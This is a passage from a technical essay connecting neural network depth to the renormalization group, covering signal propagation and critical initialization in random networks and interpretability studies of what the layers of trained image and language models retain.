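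Yaida's 2019 paper closes with a section titled "Dreams", which takes up Mehta and Schwab's idea that networks discard irrelevant microscopic details and extract the relevant features. Yaida called this an "audacious hypothesis" and hoped to realize it beyond their example, which the paper describes as "a mapping between two antiquated techniques".

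## The distribution at large depth: fixed points, universality classes and growing non-Gaussianity

The recursions for $K$ and $V$ advance the distribution by one layer. Applying them many times shows how depth changes a signal, and whether the small non-Gaussian part that appears in the second layer stays small. The results concern untrained networks, except for a set of experiments that compare a depth computed from the random starting weights with the depth at which training still works.

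### One input

In the simplest case, a ReLU network without biases, the kernel recursion is $K^{(\ell+1)}=\tfrac12C_WK^{(\ell)}$, so the signal keeps its size only if $C_W=2$. Fifty layers multiply $K$ by $1.1^{50}\approx117$ if $C_W=2.2$ and by $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$ if $C_W=1.8$. Over 200 layers, these factors become about 190 million and less than a billionth.

With biases, $K$ in the second network approaches $10\,C_b$ instead of zero, but this limit is the same for every input, and the part of $K$ that depends on the input still shrinks by 10% per layer.

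For most activation functions the recursion is a curve, and one linearizes it around a fixed point $K^*$. A small deviation then obeys

$$\Delta K^{(\ell+1)}\approx\chi_\parallel\,\Delta K^{(\ell)},\qquad \chi_\parallel=\frac{dK^{(\ell+1)}}{dK^{(\ell)}}\bigg|_{K^*}.$$

The slope $\chi_\parallel$ already appeared in the recursion for $V$. Roberts and Yaida call it the parallel susceptibility because it governs the effect of stretching an input along its own direction. Unless $\chi_\parallel=1$, deviations grow or shrink exponentially with depth.

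The activations of a $\tanh$ network can't explode, because they never exceed 1 in magnitude. The problem is instead that $K$ approaches a fixed point, so the later layers retain no information about how large the input was. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) found in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* that this convergence often takes only about four layers.

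### Two inputs: order and chaos

A network also has to keep different inputs apart. Take two inputs of equal size that lie close together, and let $D$ be the mean squared difference between their preactivations. A small difference passes through the activation function multiplied by its slope $\sigma'(z)$, and the next layer's weights multiply the mean square by $C_W$. So

$$D^{(\ell+1)}\approx\chi_\perp D^{(\ell)},\qquad \chi_\perp=C_W\big\langle\sigma'(z)^2\big\rangle_{K^*}.$$

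Roberts and Yaida call this second number the perpendicular susceptibility. For the ReLU, both susceptibilities equal $C_W/2$.

The analysis goes back to Poole and colleagues, who used $\chi_\perp$ (which they wrote as $\chi_1$) to divide initializations into two phases. They followed the correlation $c$ between the preactivations of two inputs, which is 1 when the inputs have become indistinguishable. In the ordered phase, where $\chi_\perp<1$, $c$ tends to 1 for every pair of inputs. In the chaotic phase, where $\chi_\perp>1$, even very similar inputs drift apart until $c$ settles at a value $c^*$ below 1. Simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer followed the predicted curves closely.

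They fed a circle of inputs through random $\tanh$ networks. In the chaotic phase, the circle became a tangled curve whose curvature grew exponentially with depth, and they took this as a measure of how complicated a function a deep network can compute. But later experiments showed that a network that scatters neighbouring inputs is hard to train.

### Correlation depth and trainable depth

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned the phase diagram into a length. Far from the input, the correlation approaches its limit as

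$$|c^{(\ell)}-c^*|\sim e^{-\ell/\xi_c},$$

and $\xi_c$ is the correlation depth. In the ordered phase it is $-1/\ln\chi_\perp$. The correlation length of the Ising chain has the same form, with $\tanh J$ in place of $\chi_\perp$. On the boundary between the phases $\chi_\perp=1$ and the correlation depth is infinite.

They hypothesized that a network can learn only if some difference between inputs survives to the output. To test this, they trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with $C_b=0.05$ and values of $C_W$ from 1 to 4, and measured training accuracy. Networks learned if their depth was below about $6\xi_c$ and failed if it was much greater. The boundary was the same for both datasets, for two training algorithms, and for training runs of 200 to 14,000 steps.

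The table gives the corresponding depths for $\tanh$ networks with this bias variance, up to the phase boundary.

| $C_W$ | $\chi_\perp$ | Correlation depth $\xi_c$ | $6\xi_c$ | Layers over which the input's size fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 3.6 | 22 | 1.7 |
| 1.50 | 0.94 | 16 | 95 | 1.7 |
| 1.76 | 1.00 | infinite | no limit | 1.5 |

Schoenholz and colleagues got the number six from looking at their results, and say they don't know why it should be six. At that depth the signal has shrunk by a factor of $e^6\approx400$. The evidence is the shape of the boundary, which follows $\xi_c$ as $C_W$ changes. "Trainable" here means trainable within a fixed number of steps. Networks closer to the critical point learned faster, so some of the networks that failed might have succeeded with more steps.

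An experiment with dropout makes the case stronger. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons during training, with a fresh selection for each example. Two copies of the same input therefore meet different networks and come out slightly different, so $c=1$ is no longer a fixed point and $\xi_c$ is finite at every $C_W$. The average size of the gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change, can still be stable. This separates two explanations that otherwise go together, because without dropout the mean squared gradient also changes by a factor of $\chi_\perp$ per layer. Switching off just 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and the limit followed $\xi_c$ rather than the depth scale of the gradients. (*Mean field theory for deep dropout networks*, a follow-up from 2019, reports a more precise estimate of this limit.)

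The theory's other checks vary in strength. Schoenholz and colleagues obtained their empirical values of $\xi_c$ by iterating the infinite-width recursion and fitting an exponential, so the good agreement with their formula confirms the linearization but does not test the theory on real networks. For gradients they used real networks, with 240 layers of 300 neurons, and found exponential growth and decay at close to the predicted rates. They attribute the deviations near the critical point mainly to finite size, which is plausible for a network almost as deep as it is wide.

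These experiments connect random initialization to whether training succeeds. They don't show what the layers compute after training, and a trained network no longer has the random weights for which $\xi_c$ was calculated.

### Two conditions instead of one

Roberts and Yaida define critical initialization by both $\chi_\parallel=1$ and $\chi_\perp=1$, which is stricter than being on the phase boundary. Under these conditions, neither the sizes of inputs nor the distances between them change exponentially with depth. A $\tanh$ network with $C_b=0.05$ and $C_W=1.76$ satisfies only $\chi_\perp=1$. Its $\chi_\parallel$ is about 0.52, so a difference in size between two inputs almost halves in each layer. For $\tanh$, only $C_b=0$ and $C_W=1$ satisfy both conditions.

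The training experiments suggest that the perpendicular condition matters more, at least for classifying images. In the table's second row, the size of the input fades over 1.7 layers, yet networks more than fifty times that deep could still learn. Brightening an image of a digit doesn't change which digit it is, so losing the size may do little harm there. It could do more harm in tasks where the answer depends on the size of the input.

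### Universality classes of activation functions

At criticality, the exponential behaviour disappears and slower changes become visible. Roberts and Yaida sort activation functions into universality classes according to these changes.

The first class, called scale-invariant, contains the activation functions made of two straight lines that meet at the origin, with slope $a_+$ for positive inputs and $a_-$ for negative ones. Multiplying the input of such a function by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The critical values are $C_b=0$ and $C_W=2/(a_+^2+a_-^2)$. For the ReLU this gives $C_W=2$, which practitioners already used under the name Kaiming initialization. At the critical values, $K$ stays exactly at the value set by the input, so there is a line of fixed points, one for each input size.

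The second class contains smooth functions that pass through zero with a nonzero slope, such as $\tanh$ and the sine. For small $K$, the critical $\tanh$ recursion is

$$K^{(\ell+1)}\approx K^{(\ell)}-2\big(K^{(\ell)}\big)^2 ,$$

which means that $1/K$ increases by about 2 per layer. Hence $K\approx1/(2\ell)$ at large depth. A signal that starts at $K=1$ is down to 0.058 in layer 10 and 0.0051 in layer 100, where the formula gives 0.05 and 0.005. For comparison, a $\tanh$ network with $C_W=0.8$ and no biases would shrink the signal by a factor of more than a billion over 100 layers.

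| At critical initialization | ReLU | $\tanh$ |
|---|---|---|
| $C_b$ and $C_W$ | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| $K$ at large depth | constant | $1/(2\ell)$ |
| Angle between two inputs | falls as $3\pi/\ell$ | approaches a nonzero value |
| $V/K^2$ at large depth | $5\ell$ | $\tfrac23\ell$ |

The third row is easy to miss, because $\chi_\perp=1$ for the critical ReLU seems to promise that distances survive. That promise holds only for inputs that are infinitely close. If $\psi$ is the angle between the preactivation vectors of two inputs of equal size, the exact infinite-width recursion is

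$$\cos\psi^{(\ell+1)}=\cos\psi^{(\ell)}+\frac1\pi\Big(\sin\psi^{(\ell)}-\psi^{(\ell)}\cos\psi^{(\ell)}\Big).$$

The second term is always positive, so the angle always shrinks. Two inputs that start at right angles have a correlation of 0.85 in layer 10 and 0.996 in layer 100. An angle that starts at 0.1 radians barely changes for the first few tens of layers and decays substantially only after about $3\pi/0.1\approx94$ layers. The linearized theory does not capture this decay because the ReLU has a kink at zero.

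In a $\tanh$ network the signal gets so small that $\tanh$ is almost linear, and a linear activation preserves the angles between inputs. The change in angle per layer falls as $K^2$, or $1/\ell^2$, so the total change stays finite however deep the network is. The ReLU therefore keeps the size of an input but gradually loses its angle to other inputs, while $\tanh$ gradually loses the size and keeps the angle.

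Some functions have no critical initialization. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, would need a bias variance of −4, which is impossible. The softplus, a smoothed ReLU, can't satisfy both conditions at any $K$, and neither can $z^2$ or any higher power. Two other smoothed ReLUs, GELU and SWISH, have half-stable fixed points, at $K\approx3.6$ and $K\approx14.3$, which attract the kernel from one side and repel it from the other. Roberts and Yaida conclude that anyone who wants a smooth function should use $\tanh$. Practitioners have mostly not followed this advice. GELU and relatives of SWISH are common in language models, though those models also have residual connections and normalization layers, which change the recursions.

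### How much is universal

In physics, members of a universality class share their critical exponents, the powers with which quantities grow or decay, but their coefficients may differ. The $\tanh$ class comes close to this. $K$ falls as $1/\ell$ for every generic member, with a coefficient that depends on the activation function. At large depth, $K$ is about $1/\ell$ for sine and $1/(2\ell)$ for $\tanh$. Even the $\tfrac23$ in the last row of the table is common to the class. Only the first few derivatives of the activation function at zero matter at large depth, much as a magnet's microscopic details stop mattering at large scales.

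For functions that are not odd, however, the exponent with which $D$ decays varies with their second and third derivatives at zero. One can also change the exponent of $K$ from 1 to $\tfrac12$ by choosing the derivatives so that the leading term cancels.

Members of the scale-invariant class have less in common. They share a constant $K$ and linear growth of $V$. Roberts and Yaida write that members of a class have an identical effective description after many layers, but no amount of depth makes a ReLU network resemble a linear one. The linear network preserves every angle exactly, and its $V/K^2$ grows as $2\ell$, compared with $5\ell$ for ReLU. Roberts and Yaida acknowledge both differences, calling the linear function a degenerate member and the strength of the fluctuations "not universal".

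All these power laws describe the approach to a fixed point, so they are of little use for inputs that start far from it. *The optimal activation function for the MLP* (van Tartwijk, 2024) proposes a separate measure for very large inputs, which must be computed numerically.

### The growth of V

With the kernel settled, the recursion for $V$ is easy to solve. In a critical ReLU network of constant width, each layer passes on the $V$ it receives and adds $5K^2$, so

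$$V^{(\ell)}=5(\ell-1)K^2,\qquad \frac{V^{(\ell)}}{nK^2}=\frac{5(\ell-1)}{n}.$$

The ratio on the right is the relative variance of $\hat G$, the random variance that all neurons in a layer share. In layer 11 it is 0.5 at width 100 and 0.05 at width 1,000. Two random networks of width 100 can easily differ by a factor of two or more in the variance of their preactivations, although both have the critical $C_W$.

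If the widths vary, Yaida finds that $(\ell-1)/n$ becomes the sum of $1/n_{\ell'}$ over the earlier hidden layers, a factor that Boris Hanin and David Rolnick had found in 2018. The narrowest layers contribute the most to this sum. Ten layers of 1,000 neurons give a relative variance of 0.05, and adding one layer of 20 neurons raises it to 0.3.

For $\tanh$, each layer also adds randomness, but the activation function damps what came before. If one network's signal is larger than average, $\tanh$ flattens it more, which brings it back toward the others. Write $r$ for $V/K^2$. Near the fixed point the slope $\chi_\parallel$ is about $1-2/\ell$, and $K$ itself shrinks by a factor of $1-1/\ell$, so

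$$r^{(\ell+1)}\approx\Big(1-\frac2\ell\Big)r^{(\ell)}+2 .$$

The 2 is the contribution of a linear network, which $\tanh$ resembles when signals are small. The solution is $r\approx\tfrac23\ell$. At depth 30 and width 100, the leading formulas give a relative variance of 0.2 for $\tanh$ and about 1.5 for the ReLU.

### Why the coupling counts as relevant

Roberts and Yaida call the four-point vertex relevant because $V/(nK^2)$ grows with depth in both classes. In a $\tanh$ network, $V$ falls as $1/(6\ell)$, and the ratio grows only because $K^2$ falls faster. Dividing by $K^2$ is reasonable, since physicists also rescale their variables before they compare couplings, and a small $V$ matters more when the signal is even smaller.

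$V$ grows slowly for a relevant coupling. In the Ising chain near absolute zero, for example, the chance that two neighbouring spins point in opposite directions doubles with every RG step. In the ReLU network, $V$ grows only by what each layer's new randomness adds, and without that addition it would be marginal.

An exact calculation for the ReLU favours the stronger word. Because the function is scale-invariant, each layer simply multiplies $\hat G$ by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/n$. The average of $\hat G^2$ therefore grows by a factor of $1+5/n$ per layer, and the relative variance is exactly

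$$\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^{\ell-1}-1 .$$

The average of $\hat G^2$ grows exponentially with depth, but at a width of 1,000 it takes about 200 layers to grow by a factor of $e$. The linear formula approximates the early part of this growth.

Whether the vertex $V$ keeps growing with depth also depends on the initialization. For one input, it does so only if $\chi_\parallel=1$. On the phase boundary with $C_b=0.05$ and $C_W=1.76$, a $\tanh$ network has $\chi_\parallel\approx0.52$, so each layer passes on only about a quarter of the $V$ it receives, and the relative variance of $\hat G$ levels off with depth at about $0.93/n$. The squared distance between two nearby inputs is still multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 in each layer, so its fluctuations accumulate. Schemes that vary a cutoff on the inputs, instead of depth, give the opposite result for the same coupling.

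### When depth approaches width

The first-order theory treats $V/(nK^2)$ as small. Since this ratio is proportional to depth over width, Roberts and Yaida call $L/n$ the cutoff of the theory. A network with small $L/n$ behaves much like an infinitely wide one, but as $L/n$ approaches 1, the neglected terms become as large as those the first-order theory keeps.

The exact result for the ReLU shows how the theory fails. The table is for a critical network with 100 neurons per layer. Its last column gives the median of $\hat G/K$ over the ensemble, which is the value in a typical network.

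| Layer | Relative variance, first-order theory | Relative variance, exact | Median of $\hat G/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 51 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 0.28 |
| 101 | 5 | 130 | 0.08 |

Critical initialization keeps the mean of $\hat G$ at exactly $K$ in layer 101. But in half of all networks the signal's variance has shrunk to 8% of $K$ or less, and a few networks with very large $\hat G$ keep the mean up. The signal will therefore probably fade in any single network of this shape, even at the critical $C_W$. For the ReLU, the expansion is effectively in powers of $5L/n$, so it starts to become inaccurate at a depth of about a fifth of the width. For $\tanh$, the coefficient is $\tfrac23$, so the expansion remains accurate in considerably deeper networks.

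These numbers also test how the correction grows with depth, which the published checks hardly do. Yaida compared theory and simulation for networks with two hidden layers, which mainly tests the size of the correction.

There is a further correction to the mean. In a critical $\tanh$ network of finite width, the average variance is

$$\frac12\Big(\frac1\ell-\frac1{3n}\Big)$$

to leading order, which is 10% below the infinite-width value at $\ell=30$ and $n=100$. Raising $C_W$ from 1 to $1+\tfrac{2}{3n}$ removes most of this. Roberts and Yaida argue that, as $L$ approaches $n$, one needs ever finer adjustments of this kind, which soon become smaller than a computer's rounding error, and that this makes it impossible in practice to tune such networks to criticality.

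That argument seems weak. An error of one part in ten million in $C_W$ changes $K$ in a ReLU network by only 0.01% over 1,000 layers, and for $\tanh$ it would begin to matter only after millions of layers, so adjustments too small for the computer to represent make no difference. The real obstacle is the spread between individual networks, which no choice of $C_W$ removes.

Boris Hanin, who collaborated on the book, later made the theory more rigorous in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022). He derives recursions for the higher cumulants, which measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, and solves some special cases to leading order in $1/n$. He proposes calling $L/n$ the "effective network depth" because it is a better measure of a network's complexity than the number of layers. By this measure, a network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons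 is as deep as one with 10 layers of 1,000.

Hanin's results also suggest a different limit, in which depth and width go to infinity together at a fixed ratio. The preactivations remain non-Gaussian in this limit, whereas they are Gaussian at any depth if the width goes to infinity first. For the critical ReLU, the limit follows from the random factors above. Since $\ln(\hat G/K)$ is a sum of many small independent terms, it tends to a Gaussian variable with mean $-5L/2n$ and variance $5L/n$, which depend on depth and width only through their ratio.

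### Residual connections and normalization

The networks discussed so far are plain stacks of layers, but few deep networks in use today are built that way. Schoenholz and colleagues listed residual connections and batch normalization among the indirect ways of helping signals travel further. The same kind of calculation shows how two such techniques change signal propagation at initialization.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output:

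$$z^{(\ell+1)}=z^{(\ell)}+\epsilon\,W^{(\ell+1)}\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}\big).$$

For the ReLU with $C_W=2$ and no biases, each layer multiplies $K$ by $1+\epsilon^2$. With $\epsilon=1$ the kernel doubles in every layer, which is worse than in most plain networks. With $\epsilon^2=1/L$ it grows by a factor of about $e\approx2.7$ over the whole network, whatever the depth. The exact value of $C_W$ then hardly matters. $C_W=2.2$ gives a factor of 3.0 and $C_W=1.8$ gives 2.5, whereas the same values give 117 and 0.005 in a plain network of fifty layers. The fresh weights of each layer add fluctuations with a relative variance of order $1/(nL)$, so the total is of order $1/n$ and $L/n$ is no longer the cutoff. Roberts and Yaida extend their criticality analysis to residual networks in an appendix.

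Normalization acts directly on the size of the signal. If each layer divides its preactivations by their root mean square, the size can't drift, $C_W$ drops out of a ReLU network without biases, and one layer's fluctuation in $\hat G$ no longer carries over to the next. But dividing all the preactivations by the same number doesn't change the angles between inputs. In a wide ReLU network with this normalization and no residual connections, two inputs that start at right angles still reach a correlation of 0.996 by layer 100.

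## What the layers of trained image and language models keep and discard

The data-side claim, that the layers of a trained network coarse-grain its data, can be tested. If it is true, fine detail should disappear steadily with depth while coarse features survive. Successive layers should also coarse-grain the data by comparable amounts, because every RG step changes the scale by the same factor.

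Most networks in use today are convolutional networks or transformers. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across an image, so each neuron responds to one patch. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are word fragments or image patches, and keeps one vector per token in every layer. Each layer uses attention to mix these vectors, then passes each one separately through a small multilayer perceptron.

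### Data with a known hierarchy

Nobody knows the exact levels of structure in a photograph or a sentence, so some researchers train networks on artificial data whose levels they chose. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model for this purpose. The model replaces a class label with a group of $s$ symbols, then replaces each of those with $s$ further symbols, and so on for $L$ levels, which gives an input of $s^L$ symbols. Every symbol has $m$ possible expansions, or synonyms. Different symbols never share an expansion, so someone who knows the rules can always work back to the label.

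Suppose the groups are pairs and there are three levels, with 8 classes, 8 symbols per level and 8 synonyms per symbol. The natural way to classify an input is to replace each pair with its parent symbol, which discards the choice of synonym, and then repeat at the next level.

| Steps taken | Symbols left | Bits discarded in this step | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – | 24 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
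| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Like a block-spin step, each step replaces a group of variables with one. Everything it discards is irrelevant to the label.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained a four-layer CNN on this case. They swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's response changed, as a fraction of the typical difference between its responses to two unrelated inputs. With enough training examples, the second layer became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, the third to swaps at the next level, and the fourth to swaps at the top. Each layer after the first therefore resolved one level, as the data-side claim predicts. The insensitivity starts at the second layer because a single linear transformation generally can't treat all synonyms alike. Their scaling law predicts that the network needs about 4,100 training examples to learn this, out of 16.8 million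 possible inputs.

A hierarchy in the data is not enough to produce this result. When Cagnetta and colleagues kept the levels but removed the correlations between small groups of symbols and the label, CNNs did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. They chose a network with one more layer than the data had levels, so the experiment doesn't show how a much deeper network would divide the same work among its layers.

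Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues ran a similar test on transformers in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (2024). Their data came from a four-level tree with 16 symbols at the bottom, and a four-layer transformer learned to fill in a missing symbol. Attention spanned larger blocks of symbols in each successive layer. They then froze the network and trained small classifiers (probes) to predict a symbol's ancestors in the tree from its vector. In each layer, the probes were accurate for ancestors up to the matching level and worse for higher ones. The training task did not require this order, though again the network had as many layers as the tree had levels.

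Unlike the CNN, this transformer still contained the low-level ancestors in its later layers. It had 16 vectors in every layer and added information about larger scales to each vector without dropping information about smaller scales.

A network can also have the hierarchy built in. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, compared transformers with CNNs whose filters cover exactly one group of symbols. With 16 symbols per level and 4 synonyms, the transformer needs around 350,000 examples for the deepest level and the CNN around 22,000, according to their formulas. They attribute most of the advantage to the CNN using the same filter at every position.

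Work on more realistic grammars supports the same conclusion. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) describes experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained 12-layer transformers on artificial languages with sentences of up to 729 symbols. They found attention heads that collect information about a phrase's parts at the phrase's boundaries, and so parse the sentence from the bottom up. The 2026 paper itself proves that there are weights with which a transformer parses this way, layer by layer, but not that training finds them. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that gradient descent learns the random hierarchy model level by level, but its training procedure imposes this order by training one layer at a time.

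### Image models

Features in trained image models appear in roughly the expected order. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports human labels for about 6,600 features, 200 from each layer of three image transformers (ViT, CLIP and DINOv2). Low-level features such as colours appeared in early layers, and features for whole objects became more prominent in later ones.

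Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added noise to a layer's response to an image and searched for an image that would produce the noisy response. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an older CNN, this recovered the original image accurately even when the noisy response had a correlation of only 0.3 with the original one. They found similar behaviour in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP. These layers store fine detail highly redundantly. The redundancy seems to decline in later layers, which fits a gradual loss of detail but doesn't show that those layers have lost it.

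Coarse features don't always survive to the final layers. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) measured how well probes can distinguish objects from the background in a picture. On natural images, accuracy rose over the first few layers, peaked around the middle, and in some models fell in later layers. This division between object and background is a coarse property, so a network that only removed fine detail would keep it.

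Many CNNs also shrink the image as it passes through, but their designers choose which layers do this. ResNet-50, a common CNN, halves the side length of its grid five times in fifty layers, from 224 pixels to 7, so most of its layers don't change the resolution.

### Dimension and usefulness in language models

A transformer's vectors have the same width at every layer, as *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) points out. But each layer's vectors also have an intrinsic dimension, which is how many numbers it takes to describe the ones that occur. A curved sheet in three-dimensional space, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two.

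TWO-NN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In $d$ dimensions this ratio exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$, so its median is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the dimension rises in the early layers of GPT-2 and then falls toward the output, whereas steady coarse-graining should reduce it from the start. The peak was about 19 to 22 in all six models in the study, although their widths ranged from 768 to 2,048.

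*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes what sounds more like an RG flow, with inflated dimension in shallow layers and a collapse in deep ones. But it uses a different estimator, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* found that this estimator gives inflated values at layer 0, before the network has processed the tokens. The two estimators agreed closely in the other layers, so the rise at the beginning looks real.

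Another test is which layer gives the best features for other tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer did better than the last layer on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and that the best layer was often near the middle. If depth were scale, one would expect the last layer to do best. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews these results, which cover 32 tasks and include Mamba, a language model without attention. It also describes a study of multilingual models in which the representations of different languages grew more alike until about three-quarters of the way through and then less alike. The last layers seem to return from general meaning to the particular language.

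According to *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026), models trained on large and varied data spread useful information more evenly across their layers, while models trained on narrower data concentrate it in later layers.

### How much of the input survives

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer language model almost surely gives every prompt a different final vector. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. They constructed weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case, so random initial weights almost never give two prompts the same final vector. They also proved that gradient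 descent can't move the weights into that zero-volume set. The theorem covers smooth activation functions such as GELU, but not ReLU or rounded numbers. In billions of comparisons on six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same final vector.

An injective map can still act as a coarse-graining when there is noise. For example, if we average a block of four spins with weights of 0.28, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23 instead of equal weights, all 16 configurations give different values, so the blocking rule is injective. But the six configurations with two spins up all land between −0.06 and 0.06, and a little noise makes them indistinguishable.

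The size of the differences is therefore what matters, and the study counted two vectors as colliding only if they were within $10^{-6}$ of each other. Nikolaou and colleagues also found that the smallest distances between vectors grew with depth in GPT-2, whereas coarse-graining should bring similar inputs closer together. But vectors in such models also get longer with depth, which increases all the distances between them.

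Nikolaou and colleagues also recover the text itself, which is more convincing. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until the model's vector at that position matches the stored vector. This works at any layer but needs the vectors at all positions. In the smallest GPT-2, each position has 768 numbers, while naming one of the model's 50,257 tokens takes less than 16 bits, so the vectors have ample capacity to encode the exact text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem for GPT-2's last layer and notes that recovery has a single correct answer, so the only difficulty is computing it efficiently. Recovering a prompt from its final vector alone is harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that to future work.

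The models are invertible only on the restricted set of inputs that real tokens produce. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that attention, normalization and the linear maps can each send different vectors to the same one, so the layers are not invertible as mathematical functions.

### Residual connections

Residual connections help explain why so much detail survives. Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, the input passes through by default. To remove a feature, the layer has to add its negative. Two inputs end up with the same vector only if the added terms exactly cancel the difference between them. In a network without these connections, anything a layer doesn't pass on is lost.

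They also affect how much each layer changes its input. A language model's layer contains two such additions, one for attention and one for the perceptron. At initialization, each adds a vector of about the same length in a random direction, so after $k$ additions the total is about $\sqrt k$ times as long as one added vector, and the next addition changes it by a fraction of only about $1/\sqrt k$. In a model with 80 layers, this relative change is about 22% after ten layers, 11% at the midpoint and 8% at the end. Later layers therefore contribute less than earlier ones even before training, but the decline is smooth.

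Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the same quantity in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. The layers' contributions were fairly constant in size through the first half, then dropped sharply near the middle, except in the last few layers. Their direction changed at the same point. Through much of the first half, the contributions tended to point against the existing vector, which suggests that the layers were erasing features. In the second half, they mostly reinforced the existing vector. If the early layers were erasing features, that erasing stopped well before the end of the network. The paper cautions that features may overlap within a vector, which makes directions hard to interpret.

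### Skipping, swapping and stretching layers

Leaving out one of four decimation steps in the Ising chain that starts at $J=1$ leaves twice as many spins and a coupling of 0.11 instead of 0.01. Language models often tolerate similar changes to their layers. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Vedang Lad and colleagues in which models were robust to skipping a layer or swapping two neighbours, except for the first and last layers. Andrey Gromov and colleagues, including Roberts, removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although its performance on mathematics fell.

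A network that still works after two of its layers are swapped could still be performing RG steps, because swapping two identical steps would change nothing. But each level of the random hierarchy model has its own rules, so a network that decodes one level per layer would be unlikely to work after a swap.

To test which layers depend on which, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and recorded the change in every later layer. Skipping a layer in the first half altered many later computations. Skipping one in the second half affected the predicted token but had little influence on the layers after it and almost none on later tokens. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to intermediate layers, and found that the prediction began to approach its final form around the midpoint. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the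 probabilities for the next token and does not build further features out of earlier ones.

The models did not use more layers for harder problems either. The researchers compared questions that require different numbers of reasoning steps, and also compared mathematics problems of different difficulty. In both cases, they found no shift toward later layers.

To see what extra depth adds, researchers trained linear maps from each layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to each layer of the 14-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The smaller model has 28 layers and the larger one 48, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the larger. If every layer in both models enlarged the scale by the same factor, layer 14 of one would match layer 14 of the other, and the larger model would go on to coarser descriptions that the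 smaller one never reached. The result is still compatible with a renormalization flow in which the deeper model takes smaller steps, but then the number of layers doesn't determine the scale.

Most of these measurements used only ten mathematics problems, and the models date from 2024, but other studies found similar patterns in a wider range of models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports underused depth in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 protein models and found that a subset of layers often did most of the useful computation. However, underuse isn't inevitable, since small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did use deeper layers for later steps of a calculation.

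### Why next-token prediction need not end in a coarse description

An image classifier can discard everything about an image except its label, but a language model must predict the exact next token, which may be a digit of a telephone number that appeared three pages earlier. Greenspan and colleagues note that language models are not explicitly trained to coarse-grain their data. The models represent slow variables such as topic and speaker alongside grammar and the meanings of individual tokens.

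The random hierarchy model shows what an ideal predictor should keep. In their 2025 study, Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks to predict the last symbol of a sequence. If each hidden symbol produces a pair and the tree has four levels, there are 15 symbols to predict from. The useful information is the symbol right next to the missing one, the hidden symbols that produced the two before that, the four before those, and the eight before those, and the root of the tree. These five variables are enough, and they describe the sequence more coarsely with distance from the missing symbol.

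A four-layer transformer learned something close to this. Its last layer responded when the researchers changed one of these hidden symbols, but not when they changed only how the symbol was spelled out. It also remained sensitive to the nearest visible symbol. The last layer therefore discarded a lot of information but kept several scales at once, whereas an RG step brings the whole system to one resolution. During training, the transformer also learned these variables in order of distance, nearest first, but this order did not appear from layer to layer.

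In a real language model, attention at later positions also uses the vectors from earlier positions. The middle layers may be so useful because they help predict many future tokens, while the last layers specialize in the next one.

### Recent claims that depth coarse-grains

In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) present what they call the first quantitative, position-level evidence that residual networks of perceptrons coarse-grain selectively. Their network had six residual layers and no attention. The data were 64-symbol sequences, with 16 possible symbols, from two Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The chains had correlation lengths of 1.2 and 6.7. The network had to guess symbols that they had replaced with a vector of zeros.

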